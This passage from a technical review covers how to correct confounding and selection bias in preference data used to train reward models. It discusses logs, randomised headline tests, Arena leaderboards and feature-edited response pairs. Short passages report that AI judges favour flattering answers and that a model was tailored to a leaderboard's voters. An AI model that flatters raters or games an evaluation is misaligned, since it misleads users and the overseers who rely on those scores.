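The standard corrections sometimes did worse than no correction, because the researchers had to count uncopied answers as dislikes to apply them. The four-group method did best on all three datasets. A Qwen model trained with its rewards gave safe responses to 92.6% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 83.8% when every uncopied answer was counted as a dislike in training.

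The proof of unbiasedness, however, assumes that the estimated group probabilities are already correct, and the log alone cannot ensure that. The log records only how often people copy each kind of answer, which is the product of the probability of liking it and the probability of acting. A copying rate of 30% could mean 60% liking and 50% acting, or 50% liking and 60% acting. The two estimates are interchangeable in the training formulas, so swapping them does not change the fit to the log.

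The simulation also differs from both the theory and real use. The theory assumes that liking and acting are unrelated once the text is known, but the simulated users were twice as likely to act if they liked the answer. More importantly, the researchers hid some of the copies at random, so a satisfied user was equally likely to copy any kind of answer, and the copying rate was a fixed fraction of the satisfaction rate. Real users who are equally pleased may copy a factual answer but not a friendly chat, which was the paper's reason for developing the method. The method's success in the simulation is weak evidence that it could separate those two cases in a real log.

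### Removing a confounder that the log records

Weighting deals with missing feedback. Loghmani addresses confounding with a method called DeconfoundLM, which estimates how much a recorded confounder adds to each outcome and subtracts it before training. The assumed formula is

outcome = effect of the text + effect of the confounder + noise

The test was a simulation with sports headlines. Each headline's performance equalled its sentiment, a measure of how positive it sounds, plus 0.1 times the popularity of its topic, plus some noise. In the easy version, popularity depended on the region of the team in the headline and had nothing to do with sentiment. In the hard version, sad news drew bigger crowds:

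popularity = region score − 10.5 × sentiment + noise

Ordinary training fails on the hard version because of how sentiment enters the formula for performance. Sentiment adds 1 point directly but subtracts 0.1 × 10.5 = 1.05 points through popularity, so a more positive headline performs slightly worse overall. Training on raw performance would therefore favor less positive headlines, even though the direct effect of sentiment is positive.

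DeconfoundLM finds the effect of popularity with an instrumental variable, which changes the confounder and is connected with the outcome only through that change. Loghmani doesn't name the instrument, but the team's region is the obvious candidate. East Coast teams score 3 for region and West Coast teams score 1, so their popularity differs by 2 points on average. If headlines about both are equally positive on average, their performance differs by 0.2, so each point of popularity adds 0.1 to performance. Comparing popular and unpopular headlines directly would not give this figure, because the popular ones are also gloomier. The developer can then subtract 0.1 × popularity from each headline's performance, leaving only the effects of sentiment and noise.

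Loghmani then trained a small language model on each version of the signal and measured the average sentiment of the headlines each model generated for 3,000 new articles.

| Training signal | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity entangled with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitating headlines | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Raw performance | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Raw performance, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
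| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment | 0.917 | 0.917 |

In the easy version, giving the reward model the popularity figure worked nearly as well as DeconfoundLM. In the hard version, only DeconfoundLM made much difference, and it closed most of the gap to the true reward. It also made the model mention popular East Coast teams less often, in 490 of the 3,000 headlines compared with about 1,119 after training on raw performance.

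This success depends on Loghmani having deliberately added the confounder. The data included the popularity of every headline, the simulation made the instrument valid, and popularity added the same amount to any headline. None of these conditions is guaranteed in a chatbot log. If the log doesn't record a confounder, analysts can't subtract its effect or tell from the results that it exists.

Even a recorded confounder may not have the additive effect that the formula assumes. In the earlier example of medical jargon, expertise changes which answer a person prefers rather than adding a fixed amount to every rating. Subtracting an "expert effect" would lower both answers' scores equally and leave experts' preference for jargon in the data. Loghmani acknowledged that separate, additive effects are an assumption, and turned to simulation because real data left the role of known variables unclear.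 For example, click rates on a news site may change from month to month because the audience changes, which is confounding, or because new editors write better headlines, which is an effect worth learning.

### Which assumptions the log can test

A developer can check some of these corrections without collecting new data. The log includes unrated answers, so after weighting, the rated answers should match the whole log in topic, length, country and anything else it records. If 30% of all answers concern health but only 10% of the rated ones do after weighting, the voting model is wrong. Weights that compare two language models should average about 1, and if a few of them are very large, the old answers provide little information about the new model. The developer can also use the log to check that an instrument changes the confounder, for instance that popularity differs by region.

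The remaining assumptions concern things that the log does not contain. Even if topics and countries match perfectly, all three explanations of the thumbs data remain possible, because those checks involve no comparison between satisfied users who voted and satisfied users who did not. Separating liking from acting in a log of copies also requires a further assumption, and the log is generally not enough to show that an instrument affects the outcome only through the confounder. A small randomised sample of users could settle the question about the thumbs data.

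Testing on held-out data from the same log does not fill the gap, much as it failed to reveal the faults in the robots' reward models. Loghmani demonstrated this with data from Upworthy, a news site that ran thousands of randomised headline tests. To imitate a log, Loghmani kept one headline from each training test and discarded the alternatives. In new tests, a model trained on this imitation log scored 0.74 at picking the better of two headlines, while a model trained on the full experiments scored 0.82. Guessing would score 0.5. Part of the difference between the models may be due to the amount of data, since the log held only about a quarter as many headlines.

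An uncorrected log can be quite useful, but held-out data from the log was a poor guide to how cautiously to train on it. Loghmani varied the strength of a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. The best setting was 18,000 when judged on held-out headlines from the log, but 50,000 when judged on the randomised tests. Click rates followed the same monthly pattern in the training and held-out parts of the log, so learning this pattern improved a model's results on the held-out headlines without making it better at choosing between two headlines for the same story.

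## Randomising prompts, responses and raters

Upworthy tested several headlines for the same story at once and randomly assigned which one each visitor saw. A busy month raised the click rates of all the headlines in a test, so it could not make one look better than another. Random assignment also protects against causes that nobody recorded or thought of, which no correction to a log can guarantee.

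In the jargon example, picking readers by lottery lowered jargon's share of the votes on niche prompts from 75% to the true figure of 55%. Expertise still affects how readers vote, but it can't affect which prompts they get, so about half the readers of every prompt are experts, as in the whole population. The developer doesn't need to know who the experts are, or even that expertise matters. Unconfoundedness holds because a random number generator made the assignments, and positivity holds for every combination that the developer gave some chance of appearing. The developer also knows the propensities exactly because it set them.

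Random assignment balances the groups only on average. If 100 readers judge a pair, usually 40 to 60 of them will be experts, and this variation adds some error to the vote. The error shrinks as more readers judge the pair, and the developer can calculate its likely size in advance.

### What each lottery removes

A developer can randomise any of the five decisions behind a comparison.

| What chance decides | Bias it removes | What it leaves |
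|---|---|---|
| Which prompt a rater gets | The link between what people ask and what they like | Raters may not understand or care about a stranger's question |
| Which responses appear | Links between the question and the model, such as hard questions going to the larger model | Qualities that always arrive together, and answers that no model writes |
| Which response is on the left | Any advantage of one position | A little extra noise |
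| Who judges | Differences in taste between the people who judge different pairs | Disagreement among raters, and the tastes of people outside the pool |
| Who receives a request for a rating | Distortion from relying on volunteers | Refusals |

Giving raters random prompts and giving prompts random raters both break the link between raters and prompts, so a developer needs to do only one of them. For instance, users can keep writing the prompts if other, randomly chosen users judge the answers.

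Randomly selected raters represent only the pool they are drawn from. If experts make up 20% of the pool instead of 50%, responses with jargon win 40% of the votes instead of 55%, and the developer reaches the opposite conclusion. Even when hired annotators judge randomly assigned comparisons without confounding, their tastes may still differ from those of the people who use the product.

The order of responses is the easiest thing to randomise. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer, and appearing on the left multiplies any answer's odds of being chosen by 1.65. The preferred answer is then chosen 79% of the time on the left and 59% on the right. A fixed order would give an error of about ten points, while a random order gives 69%, close to the true 70%. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) randomised positions and found that people chose the second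 response almost exactly half the time, so they had no overall preference for either position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time in the same kind of comparison. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion scenarios, the correct answer happened to come second in most of the cases that human annotators saw, so their choices can't show whether they favoured the second position or the correct answer.

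Randomly drawn responses may still be too alike. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, point out that the randomness in a text-producing system often changes only the wording, not the kind of answer. Their method, PolicyLift, sorts logged texts into a small number of strategies and estimates which strategy works best in each context. It then samples from the original system until it gets a text that uses the chosen strategy. If the system uses a strategy 5% of the time, this takes 20 draws on average. Sampling cannot produce a strategy that the system never uses.

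Randomising which users are asked for ratings does the most to reduce the uncertainty left by a log of volunteered votes. In the thumbs example, the log was compatible with anything from 12 to 960 satisfied users in 1,000. Suppose the company asks 100 users at random, 90 of them answer, and 54 say they are satisfied. Whatever the other ten think, between 54 and 64 of the 100 are satisfied. Sampling error widens that range by about ten points on each side, but a larger sample would reduce this error. If only 20 of the 100 answered, the range would be 80 points wide before any sampling error, almost as wide as the log's range.

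### Public arenas

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is partly an experiment and partly a log. Visitors write a prompt and receive answers from two anonymous models that the platform draws. They can vote for either answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad, and they learn the models' names only afterwards. Visitors therefore can't send hard questions mainly to the larger models, and a model's reputation can't sway their vote. But they choose the prompts and decide whether to vote, so a win rate shows how two models compare on the prompts that Arena's voters submit. In the votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the total.

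*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A thumbs-down may therefore mean something different in 2024 than in 2023, while a choice between two answers is more consistent over time.

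Chen and colleagues reach this conclusion by elimination. They adjusted for the prompts' language, difficulty and subject, and checked for changes to the models and the site, and most of the rise remained. The data contain no prompt text, so a change in the questions that these measures missed could explain part of the rise. One of their tests did use randomisation. It examined whether people might judge harshly just after seeing an excellent answer. The platform had chosen the models in each person's previous vote at random, so the team could compare voters who had just seen strong models with voters who had not. They found no such effect.

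Random draws guard against bias in a model's score, but not against companies choosing which scores to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions privately on LMArena and release only the best-scoring one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before Llama 4's release. Even if all of them were equally good, the highest score would be partly luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the boost at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it fades as new votes come in. An 11-point boost would raise a model's share of votes from 50% to 51.6%, so luck alone looks like a minor problem.

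Tailoring a model to the voters is a larger one. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it submitted was customised "to optimize for human preference". When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same sort of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

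Which model ranks first can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues (2026) could change the top-ranked model by removing 0.003% of the votes. They picked the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would rarely change the result. Rankings from MT-Bench, where experts judge answers to carefully written prompts, were more robust.

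### Adjusting arena votes for style

The platform doesn't choose how long or how decorated an answer is, so a model can win votes through presentation. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, from the organisation that then ran the site, introduced a statistical adjustment. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

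The style terms measure an answer's length and count its headers, bold passages and lists, and the coefficient γ for each term is estimated from the votes. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a log-odds gap of 0.41, and the estimate from votes across the site is that A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that gap. Adjusting for length reduces the gap to 0.11 and A's expected win rate to 53%.

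LMSYS found that the adjustment changed the ranking, but this doesn't show that style caused the votes, because nobody assigned the styles at random. If A's answers are longer because they include useful detail, the adjustment takes away some of the credit A deserves. Chen, Chiang and Li extended the method to emojis and positive or negative tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). They warned that the analysis "remains observational", since a positive tone may go together with better answers. Scale AI's rival arena, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also adjusts for loading time, which may influence votes but has nothing to do with the text.

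Neither these adjustments nor drawing models at random helps when voters can't tell which answer is right. Surge AI, which sells professional annotation and so has a commercial interest here, collected examples of Arena voters preferring answers that were confidently wrong. One winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

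### The Upworthy comparison

Headline tests randomise more than an arena does, because the publisher supplies the texts and the software decides who sees which. They also allow a direct check of what experiments add over passive logs. Loghmani, for example, compared Upworthy's full tests with an imitation log containing one headline per test.

The archive holds 32,487 tests. Loghmani kept the 17,682 that varied only the headline, formed every pair of headlines within each test, and retained the 41,624 pairs whose click rates differed significantly. Of these, 24,842 were used for training. The model trained on these pairs and the one trained on the log both used Pythia-12B, an open language model, and were tested on picking the winners in the same 8,387 unseen pairs.

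Their scores, 0.82 for the full tests and 0.74 for the log, are AUCs, meaning the chance that a model favours the first headline more strongly in a pair where that headline won than in a pair where it lost. Guessing gives 0.5, so the log's advantage over guessing was three quarters as large as the full tests'. Larger models did better with both kinds of data, but the gap between the two kinds stayed about the same.

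The gap cannot all be attributed to randomisation, because the log had only 26% as many headlines (7,285 against 27,745) and the training tasks differed. With full tests, the model learned to predict which of two headlines won, using the same kind of loss as a reward model. With the log, it learned to predict each headline's click rate, using squared error. Predicting click rates is harder because they also depend on the story and the month, which have little to do with the writing. Comparing two headlines for the same story cancels out both effects.

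In another respect, the comparison favours logs. Loghmani chose the surviving headline at random, so the log has no confounding within each story. A real editor would publish the headline that seemed best, and might save sensational headlines for stories that would have attracted many readers anyway. A model trained on that editor's archive could do worse than 0.74. The test also left out pairs with similar click rates, which probably made the task easier for both models.

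A fairer test of randomisation would give both models the same number of headlines and the same loss function. One model would learn from pairs of headlines within a test, and the other from pairs of headlines from different stories. The original figures measure a more practical effect, that of losing both the comparison and most of the headlines when a publisher keeps only the headline it ran.

### When the lottery fails

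Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reports that 22% of its tests may not have been properly randomised. From June 2013 to January 2014, a cache that helped the site handle traffic probably stored one version of a page and served it to everyone until it expired, then did the same with the next version. One headline might then have been shown to lunchtime readers and another to evening readers, so time could again confound the comparison. Research teams that had used the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and their findings held up. Loghmani's counts start from the full archive, so they probably include some of these tests, though the other teams' results suggest that the effect is small.

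Simply counting the users in each group can catch many such faults. If software assigns 10,000 users to two groups with equal probability, each group will nearly always have between 4,900 and 5,100 people. A split of 5,200 to 4,800 means that something other than the random assignment affected who ended up in the data. Microsoft requires every test to pass this check for a *sample ratio mismatch* before analysts look at the results. One cause of a mismatch is users going missing after assignment, for instance because one version of a page crashes before it records them.

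Groups of equal size may still not be comparable. Braun and Schwartz (2024) describe tests on advertising platforms in which a targeting algorithm shows each of two advertisements to the users most likely to respond to it. The two audiences therefore differ, and the result mixes the effect of the advertisement with the algorithm's choice of people. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it tested two models while a routing system still decided which questions each one received.

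### Why the winner won

A properly randomised test establishes which text did better, but not which part of the text was responsible. In the talk *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Yale marketing professor Sudhir (2026) gives an example from Upworthy. One headline about the death penalty put the price of an execution at $3 million. The other mentioned innocent people and ended with the teaser "But This?". The second had a 38% higher click rate, which Sudhir attributes to framing. The mention of innocent people, the teaser or the missing price could each be the reason.

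It is also uncertain whether the second headline was better. The rates come from 26 clicks in 2,974 views and 19 clicks in 3,017. If the two headlines were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur more than a quarter of the time. Randomisation removes bias, but chance can still greatly affect the result of a single test with 45 clicks.

Running thousands of tests reduces the role of chance but doesn't separate the effects of individual features. Banerjee and Urminsky, who study what makes headlines succeed, note that companies seldom vary features systematically, so their tests produce winners but few general principles. A model trained on the winners has to infer what they have in common. *From What Works to Why It Works*, an abstract of the research behind Sudhir's talk, reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on Upworthy's tests, the share of generated headlines containing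 the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. Hyperbole also increased, and the vocabulary narrowed.

A moderate advantage in the tests would be enough to take the word from 0.7% to 43.7%, whether that advantage came from the word itself or from the stories and phrases around it. That rise multiplies the odds by 110. With β at 0.1, the exact solution for direct preference optimisation produces that increase from a reward advantage of 0.47, which corresponds to winning 62% of comparisons.

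The tests also measured the effect of "shocking" only when the word was rare, because each test varied one headline and left the rest of the site unchanged. The word may make readers curious when they see it once, but they may ignore it if it appears in nearly half the headlines on a page.

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, propose giving the model written reasons along with the results. A second language model compares small batches of winning and losing headlines and suggests why the winners won, such as by opening a gap in the reader's knowledge or focusing on a particular person. Some suggestions will be wrong, so the researchers check how each one affects the quality of generated headlines across the whole training set, then search for the best combination. They fine-tune the model with the chosen reasons in the prompt. These reasons influence the direction in which the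 model moves from its starting point, and the setting β still limits how far it moves.

Human evaluators preferred headlines from the guided model 38% of the time and those from ordinary fine-tuning 31.5% of the time. Clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary all decreased, although the method targets none of them directly. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve every measure. The method helped most when there was little data, perhaps because a good reason rules out many of the accidental patterns in a small sample.

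A proposed reason can pass this check even if it isn't why people clicked. Telling a model to be specific might help only because specific headlines have less room for words like "shocking". To find out whether specificity itself attracts readers, researchers would need an experiment that changes only that feature. The evaluators' preference is also modest, and it reflects their opinion of the headlines rather than what new readers would click.

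### Training on live tests

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, has used A/B tests to train a model for a working product. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company chooses subject lines for emails that each feature one post. It previously used the first words of the post. The company tested these against subject lines from ChatGPT by splitting each post's recipients into two groups. A subject line won if its click rate was at least about 10% higher than the other's. The team discarded closer results and posts with fewer than 300 emails, which left about 50,000 examples. ChatGPT's subject lines won in 40% of them.

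On its own, ChatGPT produced subject lines that reduced visits by 6.5%, or by 2.8% when prompted to extract a phrase from the post instead of writing its own. The team then trained a reward model on the test results and used it to pick the better of the two subject lines for each post. In a further live test, this raised visits by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4% compared with the old method.

The reward model picked the winner in 66.85% of the pairs. Always choosing the old method would have scored about 60% if the test pairs had the same mix of winners as the training data, so a fairly small gain in accuracy was enough to turn a loss into an improvement. Choosing between two finished subject lines also optimises much less strongly against the reward model than training a language model to maximise its score. When Nextdoor fine-tuned a generator on the winners, the generator mostly copied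 the old subject lines, and the company did not deploy it.

Nextdoor keeps some users on each method to compare the reward model's predictions with new results every day. It retrains the model if accuracy falls by more than 10%. This small permanent experiment lets Nextdoor detect changes in readers or posts, which it could not do reliably from a log of the subject lines the model selected.

In a similar project that Loghmani cites, Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra (2024) fine-tuned language models on A/B tests of marketing emails. The models' subject lines had higher click rates than the ones people wrote.

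New tests are still needed even when results from past ones are available. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) asked language models to pick the best headline in Upworthy's tests, which had about four candidates each. Models that saw a few worked examples in the prompt chose correctly 38–40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. Fine-tuned models still made mistakes, so the researchers recommend using predictions as a starting point for a live test.

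### What a click measures

Random assignment can show that a subject line caused more clicks, but more clicks don't necessarily mean that people were better off for clicking. Readers decide whether to click before they see the content, so a click reflects only what they expected to find. In one of Nextdoor's tests, more people opened a post when the subject line was about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car than when it was "Good morning neighbors". The click rate doesn't measure whether the post's author wanted the breakup in the subject line.

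Optimising for clicks can also conflict with a publisher's other aims. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, found that ordinary language models made news content more polarising when they made it more engaging. They developed a version of direct preference optimisation that trains for several objectives at once. Someone still has to decide how much engagement to give up for less polarisation, because experiments on readers' clicks can't determine that.

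An experiment can, however, record more than one outcome. Suppose a publisher shows each of two headlines to 1,000 randomly chosen people and later asks those who clicked whether the article was worth reading. Everyone replies, with these results:

| | Sensational headline | Plain headline |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicked | 20 | 15 |
| Clicked and found the article worthwhile | 6 | 9 |

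The sensational headline gets more clicks, and the plain one gets more worthwhile reads. With so few clicks, either difference could be luck, but a larger test with the same rates would reliably show which headline does better on each measure.

The publisher should count worthwhile reads per 1,000 people who saw each headline, because those people were assigned to headlines at random. The article pleased 30% of the people who clicked on one headline and 60% of those who clicked on the other, but this comparison is not randomised, because the headline affected who clicked. The sensational headline may have drawn people who would have disliked the article under any headline.

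## Changing one feature of a response at a time

Upworthy's tests showed which headline drew more clicks, but the headlines in a test often differed in several ways, which made it hard to tell which difference mattered. A targeted intervention avoids this problem by having people choose between two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature.

Ordinary votes rarely isolate one feature in this way, because features of style tend to occur together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies votes from Compar:IA, a French public arena, and estimates the roles of formatting, length and language in one ranking model. Many of the associations overlap, partly because longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. Bold text and variety of vocabulary had the most stable links with the vote, but a developer can't infer from even a stable link how votes would change if the model used more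 bold.

### The average marginal component effect

The usual measure of one feature's effect comes from conjoint experiments, in which people choose between, say, two fictional election candidates whose attributes the researcher has drawn at random. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) traces the method's rise in political science to a 2014 paper by Hainmueller and colleagues. That paper introduced the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and its other attributes stay the same:

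AMCE = average over a of [Ȳ(ℓ, a) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, a)]

Here ℓ and ℓ₀ are two values of the attribute, such as long and short, and a stands for all the profile's other attributes. Ȳ is the share of people who would choose the profile over a randomly drawn competitor.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the measure to pairs of responses. One response has feature k, the other lacks it, and both share all their other features, z:

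AMCE for feature k = average over z of P(the response with feature k wins, when both responses have features z)

In this version, 50% means that the feature has no average effect.

Suppose answers are either long or short and either correct or incorrect. In this example, people find padding tiresome in a correct answer, but extra length makes an incorrect answer more convincing. In the log, 90% of long answers are correct, compared with 50% of short ones.

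| Long answer | Short answer | Long answer's share of votes | Share of such pairs in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 40% | 45% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 60% | 5% |
| Correct | Incorrect | 75% | 45% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 25% | 5% |

Across the whole log, long answers win 56% of the votes, so a developer might conclude that people like length. Edited pairs give a different result, because lengthening an answer leaves its correctness alone and only the top two rows can occur. If long and short answers are equally common, 70% of all answers are correct, and the AMCE of length is

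0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%

On average, then, lengthening an answer costs it votes. Long answers win in the log because they are more often correct.

The AMCE also depends on which answers the developer averages over. For a weaker model that is correct only 30% of the time, the same votes give 54%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave this weighting to the analyst and suggest either the mix found in the data or equal weights. Equal weights would give exactly 50% here, which looks like no effect, although length matters for both correct and incorrect answers. The effect is therefore worth reporting separately for each.

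The developer could get the same figures from the log by using only pairs that match on correctness and every other feature that affects votes and differs between long and short answers, but the log would have to record all of these features. Editing doesn't require such a record, because these features come from the same original in both versions.

### What the argument assumes

To get from edited pairs to a claim about people's preferences, a developer needs three premises, besides raters who represent the right population:

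- Somebody can name the feature precisely enough to change it.
- The edit changes nothing else that raters care about.
- People judge edited text as they would judge natural text with the same features.

It is hard to name the feature being changed precisely. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to measure what reward models respond to, compares two rewrite instructions. One asks for a more helpful response, and the other asks for a more helpful response with additional relevant information. Both are supposed to change "helpfulness", but they produce different texts and so test different features.

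Adding citations to an answer can change two features at once, the number of citations and the diversity of sources. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that researchers made between AI-written answers to scientific questions. After adjusting for length and other measured features, they found that each extra standard deviation of source diversity was associated with a 1.8 percentage point higher chance of winning, and each extra standard deviation of citations with a 3.5 point lower chance. Unmeasured factors could explain these associations. But if they are causal, adding citations to new sources would push votes in both directions, and an experiment might find no effect of a feature that people care about.

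Broader features are harder still to interpret. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality. When practising lawyers compared the documents in pairs, their choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time. The lawyers evidently noticed a difference, but "quality" covers so many things that their choices can't show which ones they noticed.

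Editing also tests only the features that researchers have thought of. If raters dislike a habit that no researcher has listed, both versions in every edited pair will have it, so researchers can't detect the dislike from the votes.

### Rewriting twice

Researchers usually ask a language model to make the edits, since writing thousands of pairs by hand would be slow. But models also make changes nobody asked for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever the instruction. If the originals contain typos, comparing them with the rewrites measures the effect of the typos as well as the effect of the intended feature.

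When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it can also make other changes, such as correcting typos. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with this by having the model rewrite each text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. The researcher discards the original and compares the two rewrites, so that typos have been corrected in both.

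One of the paper's tests uses a feature that should not matter at all, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. The team added typos only to reviews that did. One such review began "It wsa great" and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Rewritten again to begin with "It was great", the review still scored −5.6. The two methods of comparison give

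original − first rewrite = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

second rewrite − first rewrite = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The second line gives the correct effect of starting a review with a vowel, while the first wrongly shows a two-point drop in the score. Across all the reviews, the error from rewriting once grew as the team added more typos, while the estimate from rewriting twice stayed close to zero. Both rounds of rewriting cost only about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

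The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the unintended changes follow the same pattern whether a feature is being added or removed, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else. Fixing typos meets the first assumption, because GPT-4o does it in both cases.

Rewriting a response to change its length may well change its content too. Suppose a model adds a useful fact worth 0.3 of reward when asked to lengthen an answer, then drops the fact when asked to shorten the answer again. The two rewrites differ in both length and content, so the comparison counts the whole 0.3 as an effect of length. More rewriting back and forth would not remove this error.

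When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. Some of the apparent length bias in reward models may therefore come from how researchers measured it. These results concern reward models, which score any text instantly, whereas researchers would have to show people the pairs of responses to learn which ones they prefer.

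### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on how style affects human raters. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language, and collected 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, marked their errors, and scored their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked a subset themselves to estimate the actual number of errors. The table gives the percentage of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

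| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Under every instruction, crowdworkers marked fewer answers as wrong than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The share they marked as wrong was less than a tenth of the researchers' share for assertive answers and more than half of it for cautious ones. The researchers checked only 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 per instruction, so chance could easily explain the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%, though not the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

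The experiment did not change just one feature at a time, because the models wrote new answers instead of editing old ones. Telling the models to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters also found the simply worded answers less assertive. Hosking and colleagues could report this overlap because they had asked a separate group to score both features, which would also be a useful check in any study of edited text. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts also helps, because it accounts for real differences in accuracy between the styles.

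### Length, jargon, lists and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to the ideal design. They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten twice, as in RATE. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the winner. Paid participants in the United States and Britain judged every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

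People usually rejected extra length and jargon. In pairs with a clear majority, they chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. Four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the one with more jargon 47.5% of the time. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

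With around 90 usable pairs per feature, each human figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the results clearly show a dislike of padding and jargon but not its exact size. Majority voting also makes preferences look stronger than they are. If each vote had a 39% chance of going to the longer answer, that answer would win a majority of three about 34% of the time. The share of individual votes is the better guide for training, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts individual votes into rewards.

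People chose the more flattering version of a response only about half the time, while three commercial language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges could therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that these raters did not have.

This result doesn't show that users are indifferent to praise, because the raters were judging answers to questions the researchers had generated, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A rater who likes modern art has no reason to enjoy seeing a stranger praised for dismissing it. Users may react quite differently to praise for their own opinions, and testing that would require people to judge edited answers to questions they had written themselves.

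The edits also sometimes changed more than one feature. In the paper's sample pair for length, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one also recommends at least 30 minutes of exercise a day, mentions cortisol, and refers to "muscular fortification", so it adds information and jargon as well as words. If many pairs were like this, part of the apparent dislike of length may have been a dislike of jargon.

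### Do people judge edited text differently?

In the reward models' original training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time. In pairs edited to differ only in jargon, they chose the response with jargon 20.9% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon is more noticeable when nothing else differs. If so, the experiment overstates how much jargon bothers people in ordinary use.

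Alternatively, people may value the real expertise that often accompanies technical words in natural answers. If so, the edited pairs would correctly show the effect of jargon itself, and the natural data would be misleading. The questions and raters also differed, so the two figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

The size of the edit also matters. In the sample pair for jargon, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". Few chatbots write like that to someone asking about exercise, and a dislike of extreme jargon is only weak evidence of how people would react to a moderate amount. Several versions with increasing amounts of jargon would be more informative. Changing several features independently, as conjoint experiments do, would also make each one less noticeable.

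Rewriting can itself affect people's judgement. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised to the human originals, especially for clarity and excitement, though they favoured the original in a substantial share of cases. This is another reason to compare two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original. Using only machine-edited texts could be a problem in a study of human writing, but it matters less for chatbots, whose answers are already machine-written.

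### Pairs whose labels nobody gave

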